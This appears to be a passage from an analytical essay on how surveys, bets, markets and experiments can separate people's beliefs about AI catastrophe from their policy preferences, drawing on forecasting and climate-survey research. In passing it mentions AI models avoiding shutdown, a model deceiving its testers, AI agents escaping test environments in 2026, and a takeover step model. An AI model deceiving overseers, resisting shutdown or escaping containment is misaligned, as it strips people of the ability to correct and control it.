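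The final forecaster's prediction can stand in for the truth because she has seen everyone else's forecasts and can work out what they knew. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that each participant does best by being honest if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that participants care only about the money, start with the same beliefs, update them perfectly and receive pieces of information that are independent given the true answer.

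People who disagree about AI don't meet these conditions. In the 2023 project that paired sceptics with people worried about AI, the two sides started with very different views of how the world changes. Many experts have also read the same essays, so their opinions aren't independent. If the participants share a bias, the final forecaster will probably share it too, and the market will pay people for moving towards that bias. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the experimental evidence on related methods as limited and mixed.

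### A prediction about experts, reported as a belief about AI

Predicting other people's answers is such an unusual task that even survey organisers can misdescribe it. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the panellists then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each description, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and corrected the wording after readers objected.

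The two numbers can be very different. Suppose a panellist sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. She thinks 80% of the panel would recognise it if it came, and that 10% would choose it even if it didn't. She should predict a share of

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%.

Another panellist sees only a 5% chance, but expects 21% of the panel to choose rapid progress even if it doesn't happen. He should predict

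0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 21% = 24%.

The two panellists give the same answer, though one thinks rapid progress four times as likely as the other does. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty grew in proportion to the error instead of to its square, the first panellist should say 10%, the share she thinks most likely.

The institute had a sensible reason for the question, since people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives the organisers something to score. But the average answer can't show how likely the experts thought rapid progress was, and some of them may have misread the question.

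In their later survey on AI's economic effects, Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice. The answer is closer to a belief about AI, though it still depends on how well the panel judges. They also showed participants the earlier panel's average predictions, including 22.3% for rapid progress, which participants could have copied. But the median economist put rapid progress at 10%.

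The organisers would avoid the confusion by asking each person for both a belief and a prediction about the panel. They could pay for the prediction, and readers could see how far it differs from the belief.

### Bets and interest rates

A bet on extinction can work if the worried person gets the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030.

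If Yudkowsky could have invested the $100 at 2% above inflation, it would have grown to about $129 over the 13 years. He breaks even on average if (1 − p) × 200 = 129, where p is the risk, which makes p about 35%. So if both men cared only about the money, Yudkowsky put the risk above about 35% and Caplan below, though the bet doesn't show how far above or below.

With only $100 at stake, either man might have accepted a poor bet for the publicity. With a larger bet, the lender needs to trust that the borrower will still have the money years later, and someone who expects to be dead by then has little reason to save it. A worried person with plenty of savings also gains little from an early payment, because she can already spend as much as she likes before the catastrophe she expects.

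People could instead bet on earlier events, such as whether evaluators will find by 2030 that a model can avoid shutdown, and collect their winnings while they can still use them. But the most and least worried participants in the 2022 tournament made much the same short-range forecasts, so bets on many near-term events would reveal little about their views on extinction.

Interest rates could in principle reveal how likely savers think extinction is. A saver who thinks she may not live to spend her money will want a higher return for lending it. If she would normally accept 2% a year above inflation and now sees a 1% chance of extinction each year, she needs 1.02/0.99 − 1, or about 3%. With a 10% chance each year, she needs about 13%. Savers in rich countries lend to their governments for far less than 13%, so the investors who set these rates evidently don't expect a risk that high, or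 don't act on it.

A large country's interest rate is a more neutral measure than a survey because campaigners can't easily move it. But it reflects the views of people with a lot of money to lend, and a few thousand worried researchers would hardly affect it. A high rate would also be ambiguous, because people have less reason to save whether they expect AI to cause a catastrophe or to make them much richer.

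Share prices are even less informative about extinction. Suppose investors think that shares in an AI company will be worth twice as much as shares in a railway if humanity survives. A 50% chance of extinction halves the expected value of both, so the AI shares still cost twice as much. As with payments for survivors, the chance of extinction doesn't affect the comparison, so AI shares can be expensive whether that chance is high or low.

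### Resignations and other costly acts

People also reveal something about their beliefs when they give up money. Suppose an AI company employee owns shares that will be worth $1 million in ten years if humanity survives. If she sees a 50% chance of extinction by then, their expected value to her is $500,000, while a colleague who only pretends to be worried expects the full $1 million. Giving up the shares by resigning therefore costs the sincere person less, so a resignation like Coxon's is better evidence of sincere worry than an interview.

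But this also makes the size of the sacrifice hard to interpret. A person who gives up $1 million may consider it a much smaller loss, because the money means less to her the more certain she is of disaster. She might also get something she values in return, such as a clear conscience, public attention or another job.

Resigning also depends on what someone thinks it will achieve. Coxon left Anthropic, while Hubinger, who is also worried, has stayed. They could have the same credence but disagree about whether a worried person does more good inside or outside the company. So a resignation can show that someone is seriously concerned, but not whether their credence is 10% or 60%, and staying doesn't show that their credence is low.

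Saving for retirement is equally compatible with a high estimate. Savings are useless if everyone dies, but someone who survives will need them. A 50% chance of extinction before retirement halves the expected benefit of saving, which is a reason to save less but not to stop.

It is harder to show that a low estimate is sincere, because acting on one rarely requires a sacrifice. Someone who puts the risk near zero works, saves and invests much like people who have never thought about it. LeCun's decision to run an AI company fits his low estimate, but Musk runs one too, despite a much higher estimate.

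## Survey designs that separate belief from advocacy

Wüthrich and colleagues proved that no payment scheme can fully cancel a forecaster's stake in the decision. Besides paying forecasters, researchers can change the question, where it appears in the survey, or who can trace the answer. These designs cost less than payment, but each tests only one or two of the six links between estimates and policy preferences.

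### Fixing the policy

Researchers can ask all respondents to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe under the same policy. If these estimates are as far apart as the respondents' unconditional ones, different expectations about policy don't explain the disagreement.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues report forecasts that 272 AI experts made in late 2025 under two policy scenarios. The experts rated the risks they knew about, first assuming that nobody adopted new AI-specific measures and then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". They answered anonymously over three rounds and saw each other's ratings and reasons between rounds, a procedure known as the Delphi method. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030.

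| Source of catastrophe | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| AI systems pursuing unintended goals | about 17% | 9% |

The experts evidently thought that fairly modest measures would remove 40% to 60% of these risks. That share is r in the threshold formula, p > C/(rL), and few other surveys measure it.

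Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the measures short to avoid anchoring the answers, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. If one expert pictured voluntary testing and another a licensing law, part of their disagreement was still about policy. Each expert also saw both scenarios and could easily guess which one should get the lower number. Showing each expert only one randomly chosen scenario would avoid that.

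Respondents can still answer conditional forecasts strategically, because someone who wants regulation can exaggerate how much it would help. These forecasts are most useful alongside a separate question about support, as in the survey of economists who expected a job guarantee to raise employment but opposed it. Saeri and colleagues asked who was responsible for addressing each risk, which is different from asking which measures the experts wanted.

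### Question order and wording

Randomising whether the risk or the policy question comes first can show whether one answer influences the other. If supporters of regulation give higher risk estimates when the policy question comes first, and opponents give lower ones, their policy preferences must be affecting their estimates. If answering the risk question first changes support for regulation, the estimates are affecting the preferences.

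Either effect could come from respondents wanting to look consistent during the survey. If question order makes no difference, a policy preference could still have shaped the risk estimate years earlier. Lundgren and Tallberg asked all their respondents about risk before regulation, so we can't tell whether the order affected the link they found. No survey of AI researchers appears to have randomised the order of these two questions.

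AI researchers' answers depend heavily on the format of the question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked some participants for the probability that machines would outperform humans at every task by given years. They asked others for the year by which that probability would reach a given level. The 50% point was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey in the series, found the same kind of effect in every prediction question, although it describes the formats as logically equivalent.

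Earlier questions in a survey may also affect the answers. Participants in Grace and colleagues' survey gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. Those who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, which may have made full automation seem more remote. The wording also differed, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the earlier questions.

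Grace and colleagues also randomly assigned three questions about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment:

| Cause in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

Extinction through loss of control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more likely. Yet its mean estimate was 3.2 points higher, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the danger easier to picture. Wording alone can double a median estimate, since random assignment made policy preferences the same on average in each group.

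Changing the wording had no such effect on a question closer to policy, which asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Grace and colleagues added work on biased AI systems to the examples of safety research for some participants, but answers did not differ significantly. If many researchers had been rejecting safety research because they associate it with speculation about extinction, the extra example should have raised support.

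To separate belief from politics, survey designers most need to know whether a wording affects one side more than the other. *Questionnaire Design Effects in Climate Surveys* (Schwarz, 2014) describes an experiment with 2,041 Democrats and Republicans. Fewer Republicans believed in "global warming" than in "climate change", while Democrats' belief didn't depend on the term, so the choice of term can widen the gap between parties. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Do most Americans believe human caused climate change* reports that more people expressed belief in human-caused climate change on agree–disagree scales than when choosing between positions, with a similar effect in both parties. A survey about AI would need to test words such as "safety" and "extinction" for different effects on each side.

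### Asking for the threshold

Researchers can test whether estimates drive policy preferences by asking people at what probability of catastrophe they would change their position. A supporter of a pause who puts the risk at 20% might say she would oppose a pause if the risk were below 5%. The researchers can then ask what she would want if she were convinced the risk was 2%. If she would still want a pause, her support doesn't depend on her estimate.

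*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey that presented 933 Australians with trade-offs. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

For that half, the threshold is below 1%, so a person who puts the risk at 2% and another who puts it at 40% would both reject the bargain.

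The respondents probably did not weigh the numbers so carefully. A majority also supported a 50-year delay, which would deny many of them any benefit from advanced AI in their lifetimes. Some may have reacted to the word "catastrophic", or used 1% to mean "any risk at all". People can also choose a threshold that justifies the policy they already want, so it is better to ask for the threshold weeks before the estimate.

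### Splitting the catastrophe into steps

Researchers can look for signs that a general feeling of doom shapes people's estimates of AI catastrophe by randomly splitting respondents into two groups. One group gives the overall probability. The other gives the probability that developers build an AI capable of taking over, that it tries to if built, and that people fail to stop it if it tries. If the first group's typical answer is 30% and the second group's answers multiply to 5%, the overall estimate isn't based on those steps alone.

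People who agree on the steps to catastrophe can still disagree on the total probability. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a step-by-step model to reach an estimate above 10%, and reviewers who used the same model reached different totals, according to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*. Small differences at each step compound, so giving each of five steps an 80% chance produces a total of 33%, while giving each 60% produces 8%. Growiec and Prettner illustrate LeCun's position by setting several steps at 1%, which brings the total below 0.01%.

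The separate answers can still show where people disagree. If supporters and opponents of regulation differ only on whether governments would respond in time, their dispute is specifically about politics. If supporters are more pessimistic at every step, including the purely technical ones, a common outlook or motivated reasoning becomes a more likely explanation.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which experts first estimate each quantity alone and write down their reasons. They then discuss the quantities they disagree about most and revise their answers. A reader who doesn't know an expert's politics could use the written reasons to judge whether the same argument gets more weight when it favours the expert's side.

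When a survey asks for the probability of each step toward a catastrophe and combines the answers, someone who wants a high total can still raise every step a little. The total also depends on whether the listed steps lead to disaster or to survival. Randomly giving respondents one list or the other would show how much the choice of list changes the total.

### Forecasts that events can check

If policy preferences distort forecasts, people's errors should favor the policies they support. Supporters of a pause should predict too many AI accidents next year, and opponents too few. To test this, researchers would need to record each person's policy preference, ask for short-range forecasts, and later compare those forecasts with what happened.

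The 2022 tournament collected forecasts but not policy preferences. Both the experts and the superforecasters were considerably more accurate than educated members of the public, according to *Assessing near term accuracy in the existential risk*. But only 38 questions had answers by mid-2025. With 38 unrelated events, each about as likely as not, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting an average bias only if the bias were at least about 23 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point bias with the same probability would take almost 200 events.

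It can also be hard to define an event so that the score means what the researchers intended. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the question about government restrictions covered only an AI system's first public release. The median expert gave a 25% chance of such a restriction by 2028. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order didn't count because the models were already public, so someone who had predicted quick government action got no credit despite being right in substance.

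Even if someone's forecasts for next year turn out to be unbiased, that is only weak evidence that the estimate for 2100 is.

### Anonymity and list experiments

People who misreport their beliefs to please an audience should answer differently when nobody can identify them. Researchers can test this by telling a random subset of respondents that their answers will appear under their names.

Anonymity does less to stop people from trying to influence policy. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed answered anonymously, but they could expect policymakers to read the averages, and an exaggerated answer shifts an average even without a name attached.

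A list experiment hides each person's answer even from the researchers. *Hidden Topics* (2026) explains the method, which researchers originally developed for sensitive questions. People in one random group see a list of harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. A second random group gets the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "AI is more likely than not to cause human extinction". If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 30% agree with the sensitive one. If 45% agree with it when asked directly, some people are overstating their worry.

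*Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* reports list experiments with more than 3,600 people in each of Germany and the United States, which found that people understated their disbelief in human-caused climate change when asked directly. Supporters of conservative parties in Germany and the richest fifth of Americans were significantly more sceptical in the list experiment than in ordinary questions. If German conservatives were exaggerating their doubts to show loyalty, we would expect them to be less sceptical in the list experiment.

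The method assumes that the extra statement doesn't change how people answer the others, and that they report their count honestly. A campaigner can violate the second assumption by adding one to the count. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) drops the assumption of honesty and finds that the resulting bias depends partly on how often people misreport and how many harmless statements are on the list.

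Pressure to misreport estimates of AI risk can also push different groups in opposite directions, a problem that *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (2024) examines in general terms. An employee of an AI company may hide a high estimate, and an employee of a safety organisation may hide a low one. If equal numbers do each, the list experiment and the direct question will agree for the whole sample, hiding the misreporting. Researchers would have to analyse the groups separately to detect it.

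List experiments need large samples. If the number of items people endorse has a standard deviation of 1, a list experiment with 1,000 people in each group has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 3 for a direct question to 1,000 people. With a sample the size of Field's 111 AI experts, split into two groups, the margin would be about 37 points. Researchers also can't match a person's belief with their policy preference, because the method doesn't reveal individual beliefs.

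### Stating the other side's case

Someone who rejects an argument because of its implications may never have understood it. To test this, researchers can ask each side to write out the other's case and let the other side judge the result. Each side can also predict the other's survey answers, and researchers can score these predictions immediately.

In the 2022 tournament, people who predicted others' forecasts well saw much less danger. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives the estimates of extinction from all causes by 2100:

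| | Best fifth at predicting others | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts may have scored well simply because people tend to assume that others think as they do, and most participants gave low estimates. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% and guesses that everyone else agrees will score well without understanding any opposing arguments, while someone at 30% who guesses that others say 15% will score badly despite allowing for disagreement. This explanation is simpler than the one in *The Returns to Science*, which suggests that the best predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best. It also fits Karger and colleagues' finding that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts. A fairer test would score people only on how well they predict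 the side they disagree with.

People also commonly misjudge other groups where no obvious policy dispute is involved. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the public predicted what each group would say about the chance of AI having subjective experience by a given date. The researchers expected an average answer of 53% from the public and 44% from other researchers. Members of the public expected 44% from the rest of the public and 48% from researchers. Each group thought the other would give the higher number, so at least one was wrong.

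Even a perfect summary can't rule out motivated reasoning, since a good campaigner learns the opposing case in order to answer it.

### Repeated surveys

Asking the same people several times can show whether their probability estimates or their policy preferences change first. If people who raise their estimates in March tend to support regulation by June, but people who start supporting regulation in March don't raise their estimates by June, the estimates are probably influencing the preferences.

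*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a fixed panel has a big advantage over separate samples, because it can help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. In Grace and colleagues' survey, participants estimated the risk of extinction and also said what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 38% faster and 27% the current speed. But the survey recorded their preferred speed only once, so it can't show which view came first.

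The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that its panel's expectations of AI's impact rose over nine months. The panel would be much more useful for separating belief from advocacy if each round included one question about a pause and another about regulation.

The order in which people's risk estimates and policy views change can mislead, though. A shocking event such as Coxon's resignation could raise both worry and support for regulation, and whichever changed first would seem to have caused the other. Kestin and Soares had people choose from ranges of probability, which hide small changes, so a policy view could seem to change first when the estimate had already moved within its range.

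### An experiment with two remedies

Campbell and Kay's climate experiment, which varied the remedy and measured belief in the problem, could be adapted to AI. It would work like this:

1. A few weeks beforehand, researchers ask people whether they favour or oppose government regulation of AI, among many other questions.
2. Everyone reads the same evidence about the risk of an AI catastrophe.
3. Everyone then reads one of two proposals, chosen at random. In the first, a state agency inspects powerful AI systems and can block them. In the second, developers buy liability insurance, and insurers inspect the systems and refuse to cover dangerous ones.
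4. Everyone estimates the probability of catastrophe by 2050, assuming that nobody adopts either proposal or any other new safety measure.

The researchers should say that a computer picked the proposal at random, so that nobody takes it as a sign of the author's politics.

Suppose opponents of regulation give an average estimate of 12% after reading about insurance and 9% after reading about the agency, while supporters give 15% and 16%. Reading about insurance instead of the agency raises the opponents' average by 3 percentage points and lowers the supporters' by 1. The difference between these effects, 4 points, is the result that matters.

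| Link | Estimates after the two proposals |
|---|---|
| The estimate drives the preference | The same after both |
| The preference drives a sincere estimate | Opponents of regulation go lower after the agency proposal, or supporters go higher |
| The preference drives only the report | The same pattern as for a sincere estimate |
| A common cause drives both | Supporters are higher than opponents by the same amount after both |
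| Selection | The same after both |
| The estimate includes the expected policy | The same after both, if people follow the instruction in step 4 |

Four of the six links predict that the remedy makes no difference, so a clear effect would be more informative than its absence.

The experiment needs a large sample because it compares two effects, each of which is itself a difference between two averages. With n people in each of the four cells, and estimates measured in standard deviations, the standard error of the result is √(4/n), or 2/√n. To have an 80% chance of finding a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. For an effect of 0.1 standard deviations,

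0.1 = 2.8 × 2/√n,

which gives about 3,140 people per cell, or 12,560 in total. Testing for an effect of that size in opponents alone would take only 3,140 people altogether. If one person in five opposes regulation, the researchers would have to question about 31,400 people in step 1 to find enough opponents.

*Climate Doom and Policy Support* (Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren, 2025) describes a planned study of 10,000 Americans. Comparing 2,000 people who read about the effects of climate change with 2,000 who didn't could detect a difference as small as 4.4 percentage points. Comparing the effects of two texts could only detect a difference of at least 5.7 points, even with the whole sample.

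An effect as large as the one Campbell and Kay reported among Republicans, about 0.7 standard deviations, could be detected with around 70 people per cell. The later climate megastudy makes an effect that large unlikely. Among AI researchers, a test for small effects is hardly feasible. Even if all 2,778 people in Grace and colleagues' survey took part and were split evenly into four cells, the smallest detectable effect would be 0.21 standard deviations, or about 5 percentage points in that survey, which is as large as the median estimate.

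Separating sincere from insincere changes would require an even larger sample. To find out whether anonymity reduced the effect by 0.1 standard deviations, the researchers would need eight cells of about 6,280 people each, or roughly 50,000 in total.

The two remedies must also seem equally effective to the respondents. Imagine an opponent of regulation who puts the risk at 10% without new measures. She ignores the instruction in step 4 and assumes that whichever proposal she reads about has a 50% chance of adoption. If she thinks the agency would remove a tenth of the risk and insurance half of it, her honest estimates are

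- 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 9% = 9.5% after reading about the agency;
- 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 5% = 7.5% after reading about insurance.

Her estimate is higher after the remedy she dislikes, which could hide real solution aversion. Another opponent might expect the agency to work very well but object to giving the state so much power. If he expects the reverse of the two effects she expects, his honest estimates are 7.5% after the agency and 9.5% after insurance, which looks like solution aversion. In both cases the forecast properly changes because the person expects one policy to reduce the risk more than the other.

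The researchers should therefore test the two proposals on separate samples of supporters and opponents, and revise the texts until each group rates the proposals as equally effective. If they instead asked about effectiveness only in the main survey and adjusted for it afterwards, they would remove part of the bias they want to measure, because disliking a remedy can make it seem less effective.

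Insurance is especially hard to match with regulation as a remedy. It can't compensate anyone after extinction, so it has to stop dangerous systems beforehand, and some respondents will doubt that insurers could do this. Opponents may see mandatory insurance as a form of regulation, but if it's voluntary, the most reckless developers may not buy it.

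## What a number shaped by values is still worth

Even if an experiment showed that policy preferences change people's estimates of AI risk, people would still have to decide how seriously to take any particular estimate. Someone who dismisses an estimate because of the speaker's motive is making what philosophers call a debunking argument, which targets the origin of a belief instead of its content.

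### The debunking argument

Applied to AI risk, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The speaker's policy preference caused the estimate.
2. The preference doesn't track the truth about the risk, because the speaker would have it whether the risk were high or low.
3. So the estimate is no evidence about the risk.

It is hard to show that a preference caused a particular person's estimate. An experiment with thousands of people could show an average effect, but it could not show whether LeCun's preferences lowered his estimate or Hubinger's raised his.

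A preference may also have caused only part of an estimate. Suppose an inspector who favors regulation examines an AI model. If the model is dangerous, she reports danger 95% of the time, but if it is safe, she still reports danger 60% of the time. Someone who previously saw a 20% chance that the model was dangerous should respond to her warning by raising it to

0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 28%.

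A warning from an inspector who gave false alarms only 10% of the time would raise the probability of danger from 20% to 70%, so the bias has removed most of the report's value, but not all. The biased inspector's warning would be worthless only if she gave it equally often for safe and dangerous models. If she reported that the model was safe, against her own wishes, the probability of danger should fall from 20% to 3%.

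The second premise fails when the preference itself rests on evidence. A researcher might want a pause because he once watched a model deceive its testers, and then read later evidence as supporting a pause more than it does because he wants one. His preference has distorted his estimate, but he wouldn't have that preference if the model had behaved well, so in effect he has counted one real observation twice. The premise is more plausible for preferences people had before they knew anything about AI, such as a lifelong dislike of regulation.

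Even if both premises are true, the estimate could still be right. Inferring that a belief is false because it has a disreputable origin is called the genetic fallacy. A listener who dismisses a biased estimate of 20% should return to the probability she held before hearing it, which might be 1% or 40%.

Motives matter least when the speaker gives an argument that others can check. Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers responding to the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s separated how scientists discover an idea from how they justify it, and held that only reason and evidence could justify it. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the person who devised an argument about AI was hoping for a pause.

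However, checking published arguments doesn't reveal what was left out. A campaigner who knows five good arguments that AI is dangerous and five that it isn't can publish only the first five without writing anything false. A reader who checks those five and finds them sound will still end up too worried unless she also looks for the other five.

The debunking argument applies equally to low estimates. Anyone who dismisses a 20% estimate because the speaker wants a pause should also dismiss a 0.1% estimate from a speaker who wants faster development. Someone who dismisses every estimate on these grounds is left with no estimate rather than a low one.

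### Rudner and Jeffrey on values in science

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid the influence of values, which the debunking argument treats as a fault. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, a decision that depends on "how serious a mistake would be". We want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be, before exploding the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

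In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should state the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. Suppose tests make it 99.9% likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That might be good enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys, but not for a doctor who wants to vaccinate children. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will give one of them bad advice, but both can use the probability.

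The same division of work applies to the threshold formula, p > C/(rL). Experts estimate the probability p and the share of risk r that a policy would remove, and voters or politicians decide how much they care about the policy's cost C and the loss L. By this standard, Marcus accepts a hypothesis in his headline that AI is not going to kill all humans, while Hubinger gives a probability of "more than 10%" and leaves the decision to others.

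Rudner had already answered this objection in 1953. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability, and so must have judged the evidence for it strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and admitted that they might be fatal to it.

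Philosophers still disagree about whether Rudner or Jeffrey was right. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because public decisions differ from private ones. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, defends Jeffrey's reply and thinks scientists should still aim to keep values out.

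The dispute has practical consequences for AI because many experts' beliefs are vague. Suppose an expert can only say that the risk is somewhere between 1% and 20%, and a journalist wants one number. The expert has no evidence for choosing one number in that range over another. If she worries about complacency she may say 20%, and if she worries about panic she may say 1%. Neither answer is a lie, although the odds differ by a factor of about 25. She could avoid most of the problem by giving the range and explaining how she would choose within it. That is close to Rudner's remedy, that scientists be precise about the value judgments they make.

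### Why severe outcomes seem more likely

Values can affect estimates even when nobody has a policy to promote. In an experiment described in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* (Weber, 1994), Elke Weber and a colleague asked people to put a number on the phrase "slight chance". Most people gave a higher number for a slight chance of stomach trouble than for a slight chance of skin cancer, because stomach trouble is more common. But people who thought they were equally likely to get either gave a higher number for skin cancer.

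Weber's explanation is that people lean towards the less harmful of the two possible errors. Someone who underestimates the risk of cancer may skip a check-up and die, while someone who overestimates it may have an unnecessary check-up.

The same reasoning can move two people's estimates in opposite directions. In Weber's example, a trusted mechanic values a used car at $2,300 and an uncle values it at $1,800. Giving the mechanic's opinion 70% of the weight gives an estimate of $2,150. A buyer, who would lose money by overestimating the value, might lower that estimate by a quarter of the $500 difference, to $2,025. A seller might raise it by the same amount, to $2,275. The buyer and seller have the same evidence, and both are trying to estimate the car's true value.

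*Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2009 experiment in which Harris, Corner and Hahn tested the effect of severity without using vague phrases. Participants saw a grid in which some cells represented bad apples, and estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter would pick one at random. They gave higher estimates when the bad apples were fatally poisonous than when they were sour, although the proportion of bad apples was the same.

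Harris and colleagues later tried a similar test with real money. They asked 200 people on a London campus to estimate the chance of drawing a red counter at least once in four draws from a bag of six counters, one of them red, if each counter was put back after it was drawn. The average estimate was 45.7% when drawing red would cost the player £5 and 37.2% when nothing depended on it. The right answer is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or 52%, so the average estimate was more accurate when there was a possible loss. A follow-up study did not find this effect of severity, and Harris and colleagues think chance may explain the difference.

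Professional forecasters show the effect too, although not consistently. In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) gave 363 weather professionals in Southeast Asia the numerical probability of an impact, such as flood damage, and asked them to choose a warning. The forecasters rated severity and likelihood separately, so they could show that an impact was serious without exaggerating its likelihood. In the main study, forecasters in Indonesia and Vietnam nevertheless chose higher likelihood categories for severe impacts than for minor ones with the same probability. Those in Malaysia and the Philippines showed no significant difference.

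When the forecasters translated warnings back into numbers, they again tended to give higher probabilities for severe impacts. So the probability can rise twice, once when a forecaster issues a warning and again when someone reads it. Most forecasters said they wouldn't raise the likelihood category for a severe impact, which suggests that many raised it without noticing.

If AI experts respond in the same way when one error would do more harm than the other, those who dread extinction will lean towards high estimates, while those who think a needless pause would cause millions of deaths by delaying medical progress will lean towards low ones. Liefgreen and colleagues make a similar point about weather, noting that forecasters might understate the likelihood of severe weather because a red warning is expensive and disruptive.

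This would make values a common cause of estimates and policy preferences. Someone who values humanity's survival very highly has a low threshold for supporting a pause and may also give a higher estimate of the risk, even if their policy preference doesn't influence the estimate.

Leaning towards the less harmful mistake makes sense for a person acting on her own estimate, but it can mislead others who use that estimate. Suppose an expert's credence is 3%, but she says 6% because underestimating the danger would be disastrous. A government with C = 1, r = 0.2 and L = 100 has a threshold of 5%, so it adopts the policy. This counts the size of the disaster twice, once in the government's L and again in the expert's p. At her real credence, the policy would prevent only 0.6 units of expected loss at a cost of 1.

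### The case for ignoring the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the estimates without accusing anyone of dishonesty. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, none of which works for extinction from AI.

- **Past cases.** Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction from AI.
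- **A theory.** Astronomers can work out the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.
- **A track record.** Success at predicting elections doesn't show that someone can predict extinction.

A track record is especially unhelpful for rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored better. This assumes that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the random variation would cancel out and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, but no forecaster has a record that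 long either.

They conclude that the estimates in the 2022 tournament mostly reflect "how much different samples of participants fret about AI". This resembles the debunking argument. On their account, outlook can determine the number because evidence is lacking. This is a strong objection to treating 3% or 0.38% as a measurement, but it is less convincing as a claim that people have no evidence at all. For example, the escapes of AI agents from their test environments in 2026 bear on whether AI systems will act against their makers' intentions, though much less on whether that would lead to extinction.

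Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect inflated estimates. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and those in the AI safety community can signal commitment to the cause by giving a high number. They add that some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range.

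But a proper scoring rule rewards reporting the average of the range, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Someone who thinks 0.1%, 1% and 20% are equally plausible should report about 7%. That is well above the middle value of 1%, but it isn't a bias. The expected loss in the threshold formula is proportional to p, so the average is the right number to use.

They don't discuss why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others' freedom. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state shouldn't restrict freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

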